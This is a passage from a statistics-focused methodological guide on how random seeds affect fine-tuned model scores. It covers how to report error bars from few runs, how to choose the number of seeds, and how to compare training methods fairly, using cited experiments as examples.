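Most of the variance comes from the particular combination of initial weights and data order, and from any other randomness in the run, rather than from either factor alone. Data order accounted for more of the variance than initial weights only on SST, the largest dataset. Dodge and colleagues suggest that this is because a longer training run has more examples to reorder and more time to move away from its starting point.

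Dodge and colleagues also report that some initial weights and some orders of the training data are better than others, because the best and worst differed significantly on every task. That test is too lenient, because the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would typically differ with a p-value of around 0.01 just by being the extremes. Only three of the eight published p-values are far below that. Better evidence comes from one set of initial weights, which ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. If the rankings were unrelated, there would be about a 0.5% chance that any of the 15 sets used on all four tasks would rank in the top three every time. However, they noticed this pattern only after seeing the results.

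Summers and Dinneen likewise found that no single source of randomness stands out. Two of their image classifiers disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test pictures, whether they differed in initial weights, example order, random changes to the training pictures or only GPU noise. The start of training was not especially sensitive, since final accuracies varied nearly as much when runs were kept identical for the first 50 of 500 passes. A network with a single layer did not amplify small differences like this, so the effect depends on depth.

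The evidence is thinner for OOD scores, but they can clearly vary without different initial weights. The speech models that varied so much on volunteers' recordings all started from identical weights. In Juneja and colleagues' grammar experiment, only the example order varied, and one model still ended up outside the main basin. Tartaglini and colleagues also attribute the difference between their good and bad runs to example order, because every run began from the same pretrained weights. But they had added a new classifier to each network, and software normally gives such a layer random initial weights. Unless the classifier started with the same weights in every run, their experiment can't separate the effect of example order from that of initial weights.

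## How should results from three or five seeds be reported?

In the invented comparison, method A scored 62, 43, 69, 51 and 55 with five seeds. The team could correctly publish this result as 56 ± 10, 56 ± 4.5 or 56 ± 12.4, because "±" can stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.

### What "±" can mean

The standard deviation, 10 points here, matters most to someone who plans to train one model with the method and wants to know how far its score may fall from the average. (A 95% range for a sixth run would be 56 ± 30, allowing for uncertainty in both the mean and the spread.) The standard error, 4.5 points, describes the uncertainty of the mean. The 95% confidence interval, ± 12.4 points, is a range for the true mean, the average over an unlimited number of seeds. If many teams calculated such intervals, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

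If the team knew the true seed spread, the interval would extend 1.96 standard errors to each side of the mean. But the team has only its estimate, s, which may be too low, so it needs a larger multiplier, t. For normally distributed scores, NIST's *Statistical Techniques* (2019), a guide from the US standards institute, gives the interval as

x̄ ± t · s/√n.

To get the margin of a 95% confidence interval for the mean, the standard error is multiplied by a number that depends on how many runs there are. In a table from NIST (2015), this multiplier is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. For method A, with five runs and a standard deviation of 10, the margin is 2.78 × 10/√5 = 12.4 on either side of the mean.

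The next table gives these quantities in units of s. The 95% interval for the true seed spread, in the last column, comes from GraphPad, a maker of statistics software.

| Runs | Standard error | 95% t-interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58s | ± 2.48s | 0.52s to 6.29s |
| 5 | 0.45s | ± 1.24s | 0.60s to 2.87s |
| 10 | 0.32s | ± 0.72s | 0.69s to 1.83s |
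| 25 | 0.20s | ± 0.41s | 0.78s to 1.39s |
| 100 | 0.10s | ± 0.20s | 0.88s to 1.16s |

For the same standard deviation s, going from three runs to five halves the width of the 95% confidence interval for the mean. Using 1.96 in place of the t value makes the interval too narrow, so it would contain the true mean only 81% of the time with three runs and 88% with five.

Standard error bars are the easiest of the three to misread because they are the shortest. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* points out that the mean plus or minus one standard error is a 68% confidence interval with many runs, but only a 58% interval with three. These bars are nevertheless common in other sciences. Of the journal articles with bar graphs surveyed for *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, 77.6% showed standard errors and 15.3% showed standard deviations.

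Unless a report defines the number after "±", readers can't tell how much results varied between seeds. Boglioni and colleagues gave OLMo2's accuracy on MNLI over three runs as 84.1 ± 5.1, without defining the second number. If it is a standard deviation, the standard deviation across seeds is 5.1 points. It would be 8.8 points if the number were a standard error, and 2.1 points if it were the half-width of a 95% t-interval.

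### How little a few runs reveal about the spread

With three runs, the true spread σ could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed spread s. This interval assumes that scores are normally distributed, in which case (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of runs. The interval extends much further above s than below it because large deviations are rare, so a few runs will often miss them. NIST describes the same problem in measurement laboratories, where a few measurements tend to look more precise than they are.

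With three runs, the probability that the sample standard deviation s is below k times the true value is 1 − exp(−k²). This means s is too low 63% of the time and less than half the true value 22% of the time, so a small spread over three seeds is weak evidence that a method is stable.

Showing that one method is more stable than another takes even more runs. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to choose the right function for a request from a short list of healthcare functions. They compared ordinary training with several kinds of distillation, in which the small model also learns from a larger model's answers. The most stable kind had a spread of 2.8 points over four seeds, compared with 4.8 over six seeds for ordinary training, and they describe its variance as lower than the baseline's. But with so few runs, the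 F-test, a standard test for comparing two variances, reaches significance at the 5% level only if one spread is at least 3.9 times the other. With three runs of each method, the required ratio is 6.2.

Pooling can help when a team has trained several methods with a few seeds each. With five methods and three runs of each, the team can average the five variances to get one estimate with ten degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for each mean shrinks from ± 2.48 to ± 1.29 times the spread. This is valid only if the methods have similar spreads, which a test on so few runs can't establish. In the distillation study, the spreads ranged from 2.8 to 48.7 points, so a pooled figure would have been far too large for some methods and too small for others.

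### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

Training one recipe with three seeds can cast doubt on a whole series of comparisons. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. For weeks they had interpreted differences in accuracy between training sets and recipes based on single runs. Then they trained a Qwen model with 36 billion weights on one recipe with three seeds. The seed set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples. The training data, the settings and the 1,000 test questions stayed the same, and the model always chose its most probable next word, so generation added no noise.

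| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The overall scores have a mean of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The standard error is 4.4/√3, or 2.5, and multiplying by 4.30 gives a 95% interval of ± 10.9, from 62.9 to 84.7. The model scored 77.2 before fine-tuning, which is well inside the interval, so these runs don't show whether this recipe raises or lowers accuracy on average.

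Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions after this test because none of the differences behind them was larger than the 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds. The 95% interval for their estimate of the spread, 4.4 points, runs from 2.3 to 27.7, so the noise in their other comparisons may have been much smaller or much larger than the estimate. They measured the spread for only one recipe and one family of models, and they treat its use elsewhere as an assumption.

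Accuracy varied more with the seed than some other measures did. In the three runs, the median length of the model's reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words, and nearly all of the reasoning was in Greek. A team therefore needs to estimate the spread across seeds separately for each measure it reports.

### Why every run should be shown

Two of the Greek runs scored about 76, and the third scored nearly eight points lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that this may be an occasional failure in which logic and instruction-following get worse together. The logic score is an average over statements whose correct labels are "true", "false" and "unknown". In one pair of runs that differed only in the seed, the first run labelled 84.7% of the true statements correctly and the second labelled 17.3% correctly, while results on the other two labels were unaffected. The second run answered "unknown"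 where the first had answered "true", so a single difference in behaviour produced many errors.

A symmetric interval is misleading if there are two kinds of run. Suppose that ordinary runs score about 76 and bad ones about 69. The true mean must then lie between 69 and 76, depending on how often bad runs occur, but the t-interval extends to 84.7. Readers need to know how often runs go wrong, and three runs are too few to estimate this well. One bad run in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

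The three runs may also all be of the same kind. Three draws from a normal distribution will include two this close together, relative to their range, about 4% of the time. The low run's unusual number of badly formatted answers is better evidence than the spacing of the scores that something different happened in that run.

The distillation study has a more extreme case, in which two runs of one method averaged 85.2% and the third scored 0.9%, because on nearly every question the model stopped writing before it named a function. The published summary is 57.1 ± 48.7. One standard deviation above the mean is more than 100%, and the 95% t-interval would run from −64% to 178%.

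Listing the scores also lets readers check how researchers interpret them. Sumit and colleagues report that another distillation method's runs form two clusters, with two of five seeds collapsing and the rest scoring close to the baseline or slightly below it. The scores were 31.5, 48.7, 62.2, 81.1 and 82.0, and the baseline averaged 82.6. The third score is 20 points below the baseline, and the five look more like a continuous range than two clusters, which readers couldn't have seen from the mean and standard deviation alone.

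A graph can show every run as easily as a table can. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* recommends plotting each point when samples are small, and the points from three or five runs take up no more space than a bar.

### Disagreement on single examples

Two runs can get the same score while disagreeing on every question, as the floor effect near 50% showed. The standard deviation doesn't measure this disagreement, so *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) compares the standard deviation with six other measures.

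A simple measure of how much runs differ is pairwise disagreement, the share of test examples on which two runs give different answers, averaged over all pairs of runs. Du and Nguyen also consider Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to each label. The divergence can detect differences in confidence even when two runs predict the same labels.

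Models trained with different seeds can get nearly identical scores while making different decisions. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model that sorts messages, for example by choosing which department should handle a request. Four seeds all scored between 86.8% and 86.9% on 1,065 in-distribution examples, a difference of about one correct answer. Yet changing the seed changed 9.5% of the model's decisions, or about 100 of them. Retraining could therefore send someone's request to a different department, and the stable overall score would not help that person.

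Zhou and colleagues' 2025 study of 13 language tasks measured consistency, the share of examples on which two runs agree, and also the share that both runs get right. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the seed spread was about a quarter of a point. Two runs gave the same answer to 94.8% of the questions and were both right on 82.4%. The second figure is needed because two models that always follow the same shortcut agree on every HANS example, including the ones they get wrong.

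On a test with two labels, disagreement also separates the two parts of the seed variance. If a share pᵢ of runs get example i right, two runs disagree on it with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is twice the variance of that single answer. So if the average disagreement is d and the test has N examples, the single-example part of the variance is

d/(2N),

and the rest of the variance comes from covariance between examples. (With more than two labels, d should count only the examples that one run gets right and the other gets wrong.) On BoolQ, d is 5.2% and N is 3,270, so single-example changes alone would produce a spread of 0.28 points. The observed spread was 0.27, which suggests that the changes mostly cancelled out, unlike those on HANS.

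Standard deviation and disagreement can rank methods differently. Du and Nguyen trained BERT-large on MRPC, the paraphrase task, using five training recipes with ten seeds each. The recipe with the smallest standard deviation, 0.7 points, had the second-highest disagreement, 8.8%. Another recipe had a slightly larger standard deviation, 0.8 points, but the lowest disagreement, 7.1%. Du and Nguyen conclude that the two measures capture different aspects of instability, and they recommend adding finer measures when the standard deviation is small.

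Some of that conflict may be noise in the standard deviations. With ten runs, an observed standard deviation of 0.7 is compatible with a true one between about 0.5 and 1.3, and the five recipes' observed values ranged only from 0.7 to 1.3. Disagreement is usually easier to estimate from a few runs, because every test example contributes to it directly. When Du and Nguyen recalculated their measures on random halves of the test data, the results hardly changed.

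### Choosing a seed

Picking the seed with the best test score makes a method look better than it is. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, reporting the best of five would add almost 12 points to a method's score on average. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes that some researchers choose seeds to optimise performance, and that papers rarely acknowledge that training is unstable.

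Fixing one seed in advance avoids this bias, but the result still depends on which seed happens to be chosen. With seed 123, one of the distillation methods scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for ordinary training. Averaged over all their seeds, the distillation method scored 61.1% and ordinary training scored 82.6%.

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) studied how language researchers use seeds by searching the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for papers containing both "random seed" and "neural network". Of the 100 results, 85 were relevant, and they dated from 2015 to 2021.

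| Use of seeds | Papers | Bethard's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed | 24 | risky |
| Comparing methods over runs that differ only in the seed | 24 | risky |
| Choosing the best model | 12 | safe |
| Combining several models | 13 | safe |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 | safe |

By this count, 48 of the 85 papers (56%) used seeds in a risky way. The survey covered only papers that mention seeds, so it doesn't measure how common each use was in the field as a whole. Bethard expects that most of the rest used one fixed seed, so the true share of fixed-seed papers is probably higher.

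Two of the verdicts are open to dispute. Bethard counts choosing the best seed as safe if the choice is based on separate validation data, because the seed is then just another setting to tune. That is reasonable for a team that needs one good model. But it doesn't help much with out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour, because validation data usually resemble the training data, and scores on them often don't predict OOD scores. The result is also still a single run, which is weak evidence of what another team would get from the same method.

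Bethard also calls it risky to compare methods over several seeds, a practice that Reimers and Gurevych (2017) helped to promote in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*. Bethard argues that a method's results also depend on other settings, such as the learning rate, so varying only the seed samples a narrow set of the models it can produce. This is a good reason to limit the conclusion to the settings that the team used, but not to run fewer seeds. For comparing the best models from two methods, Bethard suggests tuning the seed and then resampling the test questions. That measures how much those two models' scores depend on the choice of test questions, but leaves out the variation between training runs.

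### What to report

The next table lists what a reader needs to interpret a result from a few seeds, using the Greek study as an example.

| Item | Greek reasoning study |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3 |
| What the seed varied | initial adapter weights, order of examples |
| What stayed fixed | pretrained model, training data, settings, test questions |
| Every score | 76.2, 68.7, 76.4 |
| Mean and labelled error bar | 73.8, 95% t-interval 62.9 to 84.7 |
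| Seed spread | 4.4 points |
| Item sampling error, given separately | ± 3.4 points (apparently a 95% interval) |
| Single-example and covariance parts of the variance | not given |
| Failed runs | none excluded |
| How the team chose the seeds to report | all three reported |

Item sampling error should be reported on its own line because adding seeds does not reduce it. Khan and Misri, for instance, report a seed spread of 0.1 points and an item sampling error of 1.0. They also state how many runs each average includes and leave the spread blank where they had only one run.

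A team should define what counts as a failed run, preferably before it sees the results. Du and Nguyen count a run as failed if its final accuracy is no better than always giving the most common label. Sumit and colleagues used a threshold of 55%, under which two of the five runs listed earlier failed. With a threshold of 40%, one would have failed, and with 65%, three. The definition should depend on the training loss or the in-distribution score, never on the OOD score, because dropping runs for a low OOD score would remove the variation that the experiment is meant to measure. If a team excludes failed runs from its average, it should also report how many there were and the average with them included.

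A good example of clear reporting is a replication of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from training data that never mention it. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and had it write number sequences, then fine-tuned a student model on the sequences and asked it to name its favourite animal. For most of the animals tested on Qwen2.5-7B, students named the teacher's animal more often than control students did.

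One paper used five seeds per condition and explains that each seed set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples. The 10,000 training examples for each animal stayed the same across seeds. The graph of the main result shows each seed as a point, along with the mean and a 95% interval labeled as a t-interval over seeds. The paper also states that it did not correct for testing many animals at once, and it warns against treating a clear result for one animal as a significant finding by itself.

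Stating what stayed fixed also lets readers see what the intervals leave out. The teacher generated the sequences for each animal only once, so the intervals don't include the variation from generating a new set.

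## How many seeds does a comparison of two training methods need?

Suppose method B in the invented case scores 54, 58, 66, 60 and 62 on the second test over five seeds. Its mean is 60, which is 4 points above method A's mean of 56, and its seed spread is 4.5 points. Whether five runs of each method are enough to trust that lead depends on how much the scores vary between seeds and how small a difference the team wants to detect.

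### The sample-size formula

Let Δ be the true difference between the two methods' means, σ the seed spread (the same for both methods, for simplicity) and n the number of runs of each method. Each mean has a variance of σ²/n. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the observed difference between the means has a standard error of

SE = σ√(2/n).

A two-sided test at the 5% significance level declares a difference when the observed one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the methods are equally good, that happens by chance in 5% of experiments. If they really differ by Δ, the observed difference varies around Δ instead. It will pass the threshold in 80% of experiments if Δ is 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The experiment then has a power of 80%. So Δ must equal (1.96 +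 0.84) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

n ≈ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ/Δ)².

Here z₁ is the value for significance (1.96 at the 5% level) and z₂ is the value for power (0.84 for 80%, 1.28 for 90%). At 5% significance and 80% power, n is about 15.7 × (σ/Δ)². Halving the difference to be detected, or doubling the spread, quadruples the number of runs needed. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more runs.

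The table applies the formula to the spreads that earlier studies measured for BERT-base, rounding up to whole runs.

| Test | Seed spread (points) | Runs per method to detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 0.24 | minimum | minimum | minimum |
| Stress test, word overlap | 0.90 | 13 | 4 | minimum |
| HANS, all examples | 1.51 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| Stress test, numerical | 3.76 | 222 | 56 | 9 |
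| HANS, word overlap, shortcut fails | 12 | 2,261 | 566 | 91 |

The formula treats σ as known, but a real test must estimate it from the same runs. Correcting for this adds about one run per method, so detecting a two-point difference takes about 10 runs per method on HANS and 57 on the numerical test. "Minimum" means that the formula gives a number below one, so the limit is the two runs per method that a t-test needs to estimate a spread. On MNLI, two runs per method would detect a two-point difference about 97% of the time.

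No single number of seeds suits every test set. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends at least 10 seeds and calls 30 comfortable. Ten runs would be about right to detect a two-point difference on HANS, more than needed on MNLI and far too few on the numerical test.

If the spreads differ, σ_A² + σ_B² replaces 2σ² in the formula. In the invented case that sum is 100 + 20 = 120, so detecting a true difference of 4 points would take 59 runs of each method, or 60 with the correction. Comparing several methods at once also takes more runs of each. A team that makes ten comparisons can keep the chance of any false positive below 5% by testing each at the 0.5% level (the Bonferroni correction). This raises z₁ to 2.81 and the number of runs by 70%.

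In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the study of models that reason in Greek, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same formula with their seed spread of 4.4 points and a power of 90%. Confirming their largest single-run difference, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each recipe, and confirming a difference of 3.2 points would have taken about 40, both more than they could run.

### When the spread comes from a small pilot

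The Greek study's estimate of the spread came from three runs, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the spread, so if the true spread is twice the estimate, the comparison needs four times as many runs. Confirming the 6.3-point difference could therefore take anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs. For any three-run pilot, the 95% interval for the number of runs needed extends from about a quarter of the calculated number to 40 times that number.

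Small samples tend to underestimate the spread, so the error more often leads to too few seeds than too many. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Detecting a difference of 0.9 times the true spread takes 17 seeds. If a five-run pilot underestimates the spread by 40%, which is not unusual, the calculation gives 7.

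Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, measured how often this goes wrong, using 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. In each simulated experiment, they drew five pilot runs per method, calculated how many runs would give 80% power, and drew that many new runs. The aim was to show that two methods were practically equal, but showing a difference involves the same problem of estimating the spread. The experiments succeeded only 66% of the time with one definition of "practically equal" and 60% with a stricter one. Two-thirds of the pilots underestimated the number of runs needed, partly because a few seeds gave unusually bad models. Even a pilot of ten runs has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

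To correct this, they replace the pilot's variance with its upper 80% confidence limit. This raised the success rates to 80% and 78% but took about one and a half times as many runs in total. If scores are normally distributed, using the limit multiplies the calculated n by 1.7 for a pilot with five runs of each method and by 2.4 for one with three runs of each. With three runs of a single method, as in the Greek study, the factor is 4.5, which raises the number of runs from 11 to 46.

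Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot. That is good advice for estimating σ, but on HANS the pilot would be larger than the experiment it was meant to plan. If there are published runs of the same model, recipe and test set, estimating σ from those takes less compute. The main experiment should use new runs, as Knopov and Shvai advise, because reusing the pilot runs makes the number of runs depend on results that the test also includes.

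The other input, Δ, should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice. In another example, Colas and colleagues used the difference found in their pilot, 1,382 points of reward between two versions of an algorithm. The standard error of that difference was about 745, so the true difference could easily have been half as large, which would have taken about four times as many seeds to detect. Luckily, ten seeds of each version were enough to detect a difference (p = 0.0037).

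### Welch's t-test, the bootstrap and permutation tests

In any statistical test comparing the two methods, n is the number of training runs, not the number of test questions, so Krishnamachari advises reducing each run to a single number before doing any other calculation.

Welch's t-test compares two means without assuming that the methods have equal spreads. It divides the observed difference by its estimated standard error:

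t = (x̄_B − x̄_A) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B).

In the invented case, t = 4/√(100/5 + 20/5) = 4/4.9 = 0.82. The test compares this with a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom, here 5.5, depend on both spreads, and gives p = 0.45. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −8 to +16 points, so these runs are compatible with a large advantage for either method.

The bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution. It draws new samples with replacement from each method's scores, recalculates the difference thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With few runs, the observed scores vary too little to represent all the scores that could have occurred. On average, the bootstrap variance of a mean is only (n − 1)/n of the true variance, which makes it a third too low with three runs. With two runs per method, the bootstrap is close to useless. Knopov and Shvai show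 that its 95% interval then excludes zero whenever the two methods' score ranges don't overlap, which happens a third of the time even if the methods are identical.

Colas and colleagues checked the bootstrap and Welch's test by splitting 42 runs of one algorithm at random into two groups and comparing the groups as if they were two methods. With five runs in each group, the bootstrap found a significant difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. In a separate example, they ran the same program with two sets of five seeds, and both tests found a significant difference, with p = 0.031 from Welch's test. They recommend Welch's test over the bootstrap, and a significance level stricter than 5%.

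Resampling only the test questions is worse still, because it ignores variation between seeds. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai where that variation was large, 95% intervals computed this way contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, and extra runs did not help.

A permutation test measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs of each method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three. Even if every run of B beats every run of A, the real division and its mirror image are equally extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, and the test cannot reach the 5% level. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of means, has the same limit. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Nugent and Deng (2026) use it in *Procedural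 Adversarial Learning* to compare ways of training vision models by the largest error that a search can find.

| Test | Fewest runs per method for p < 0.05 | Main problem with few runs |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | 2 | relies on roughly normal scores |
| Bootstrap interval | 2 | too many false positives |
| Permutation or Mann–Whitney | 4 | cannot reach significance with 3 |
| Permutation of paired runs | 6 pairs | cannot reach significance with 5 |

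Welch's test is the best default for three to ten runs. From about five runs per method, a permutation test is a useful check when the scores look far from normal, although it can also give a low p-value when the methods have equal means but different spreads. With more runs, permutation tests can give strong evidence. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one accuracy effect, a 6.9-point difference between kinds of training recipe, still held after the seed noise was discovered. A permutation test over 15 separately trained models gave p = 0.0008 for this difference, even though it was hardly larger than the 6.3-point difference that single runs could not confirm.

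None of these tests can account for a kind of failure that never occurred in the sample. If one run in twenty collapses, five runs of a method will include no collapse 77% of the time.

### Pairing runs by seed

A team can run both methods with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on, and analyse the difference within each pair. This helps if a seed that is good for one method tends to be good for the other. Let r be the correlation between the two methods' scores over shared seeds. With equal spreads, the standard deviation of the within-pair difference is

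σ√(2(1 − r)),

and the number of pairs needed is 1 − r times the number of runs per method without pairing. A correlation of 0.5 halves the cost. A correlation of zero leaves it unchanged, and a negative correlation raises it.

The benefit of pairing seeds can be very large in simulations. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared government policies learned by a program in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a basic income. The seed controlled the economy's starting conditions, its random events and the learning. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one policy objective, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

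There is less reason to expect this in fine-tuning. A shared seed can give two methods the same initial weights and the same order of examples, but training amplifies small differences, so the two runs may soon diverge. Most of the variance that Dodge and colleagues measured came from the combination of initial weights and example order, and a new training method may well change which combinations work well. If the methods draw random numbers at different points in the code, the same seed may not even give them the same example order.

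The measured correlations are mixed. Knopov and Shvai compared pairs of settings for small image classifiers, with ten shared seeds per pair, and found correlations of −0.23 and −0.44, neither distinguishable from zero. For BERT models that shared a pretraining seed, the correlation between two learning rates on a sentiment task was 0.48 over 25 pairs. Other BERT comparisons, with only five pairs each, gave correlations from −0.51 to +0.80, about the scatter expected by chance from five pairs. The clearest positive correlation comes from models that shared their pretraining, so pairing by pretrained checkpoint is probably more useful than pairing by fine-tuning seed alone.

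Pairing also has a drawback when runs are few. A paired test estimates the spread from n differences instead of 2n scores, so it needs a larger t multiplier. With three runs per method, the multiplier is 4.30 instead of 2.78, and if the two methods have equal spreads, pairing narrows the interval only when the correlation r is above about 0.58. With five runs, the threshold is about 0.31. In the invented case, r is 0.37, and pairing lowers the standard error from 4.9 to 4.2 points but narrows the 95% interval only from ± 12.2 to ± 11.6.

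Teams should decide whether to pair the runs before they see the results, and then analyse them as planned. Trying both analyses and reporting the narrower interval would make the result look more certain than it is. When the correlation between paired runs is negative, the unpaired interval is narrower than the paired one and understates the uncertainty.

Pairing can also rule out other explanations. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight model in 16 matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same answers, the same random rewards and the same initial adapter weights. When the later checkpoint improved more, the difference could not have come from the answers or the rewards.

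### What makes a comparison fair

Extra runs reduce noise, but they can't remove the bias that comes from treating the two methods differently. In a fair comparison, the team gives both methods the same number of runs and the same tuning effort, and uses the same rule to choose which checkpoints and runs to report.

Running one method more times than the other wastes effort even when it causes no bias. Teams often copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper that reports a single run. If they run their own method n times, the standard error of the difference is σ√(1 + 1/n), which never falls below σ however large n is. On HANS, such a comparison could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 4 points, even if σ were known exactly.

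Comparing the best of many runs with a single run is worse, because it favours the method with more runs. Dodge and colleagues ran BERT-large hundreds of times, and their best run reached a validation score of 77.3% on RTE. Earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model and training set-up. On the paraphrase task MRPC, their best BERT run scored 91.4, above the published scores of the newer models XLNet (89.2), RoBERTa (90.9) and ALBERT (90.9). Those four scores alone would make the oldest model look like the best. The best score was still rising at the largest number of runs they tried.

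The best run can score far above the average. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues, a model began at 13.5% accuracy on arithmetic problems. After training with random rewards, the best of 16 runs reached 80.0%, but the average was 18.0%. The best run is useful for learning what the model can reach at all, which is what they were studying, but it is a poor guide to what a user should expect from one run.

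Some teams train many models and keep the best, and they can sensibly compare methods by the best of n, as long as n is the same for both. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposes plotting the expected best validation score against the number of models trained. In its case studies, the best model depends on this number, so a method that wins with 5 trials can lose with 50. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the earlier paper's estimate of the expected best score is biased and tends to be too low, and derives an unbiased one. Method A's five scores show how such a bias can arise. If three are drawn without replacement, the best of them averages 65.5, but drawing with replacement lowers the average to 63.6 because the same score can be picked more than once.

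Tuning is harder to equalise, because the search for good settings is partly random. Bouthillier and colleagues compared two ways to estimate a method's average performance from 100 runs. The ideal way repeats the whole search for every run, which took 1,070 hours. Tuning once and reusing the settings took 21 hours, but it leaves an error that extra runs can't remove, because all the runs share the luck of that one search. As with correlated test examples, if ρ is the average correlation between runs caused by the shared choices, the variance of their mean levels off at ρ times the variance of a single run. With ρ = 0.1, no number of runs gives a more precise estimate than ten independent runs would.

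As a remedy, Bouthillier and colleagues propose varying everything else that is random, including the division of the data into training and test sets. When they varied only the initial weights, even 100 runs were worth at most about two ideal ones. When they varied every source except the tuning, 100 runs were worth between 2 and 100 ideal ones, depending on the task, with no extra computation. They measured this on data like the training data. For an OOD comparison, a team can redraw the training examples while keeping a challenge set such as HANS fixed. The team then learns which method does better on training sets of this kind, which is a broader result than it would get by varying the seed alone. The spread may also be larger, so the team should measure it again before using the sample-size formula.

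They also suggest judging whether a difference is large enough to matter by estimating the probability that A scores higher than B when both are run once under the same conditions, rather than by requiring a minimum lead in points. They call A better if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, 75% corresponds to a difference in means of about 0.95σ. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 19 runs per method. In the invented case, B scores higher with three of the five seeds, or 60%.

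In simulations based on their five tasks, single-run comparisons declared a false improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real ones. With 50 runs, the probability rule declared a false improvement about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the real ones. Comparing averages over 50 runs missed about 90% of real improvements because the threshold required a lead of about two standard deviations, the typical size of a published improvement.

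Teams should also fix the number of runs in advance. A team that tests after every few seeds and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 has several chances of getting a false positive, and with five checks the rate rises from 5% to about 14%. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two small networks that learn to act in a grid world, avoids this with a plan written before any training. The plan fixed the networks, the task, the training budget and the rule for choosing the seeds, and both networks used the same 30 seeds.

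### When only three runs are affordable

Large models often cost too much to train that many times. The sample-size formula can then be used in reverse to find the smallest difference that a given number of runs can detect. The table gives this difference for a t-test with 80% power at the 5% significance level, including the small-sample correction.

| Runs per method | Smallest detectable difference | On MNLI (points) | On HANS (points) | On the numerical test (points) |
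|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1σ | 0.7 | 4.7 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 2.0σ | 0.5 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1.3σ | 0.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.9σ | 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Three runs can therefore support a claim about a large effect. If a new method raises BERT's HANS score by 15 points in all three runs, the seed is not a plausible explanation. But if the true gain is 2 points, a comparison with three runs of each method will detect it only about a quarter of the time. The gain published in those cases will usually be too large, because with so few runs a difference usually has to exceed 2 points to be significant.

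A non-significant result is just as easy to misread. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a study of models of droplets, notes that three seeds can rule out a large effect but can't show that there is no effect. It counts a difference as significant only if the difference exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. With three runs of each method, that threshold corresponds to p = 0.07, which is slightly lenient.

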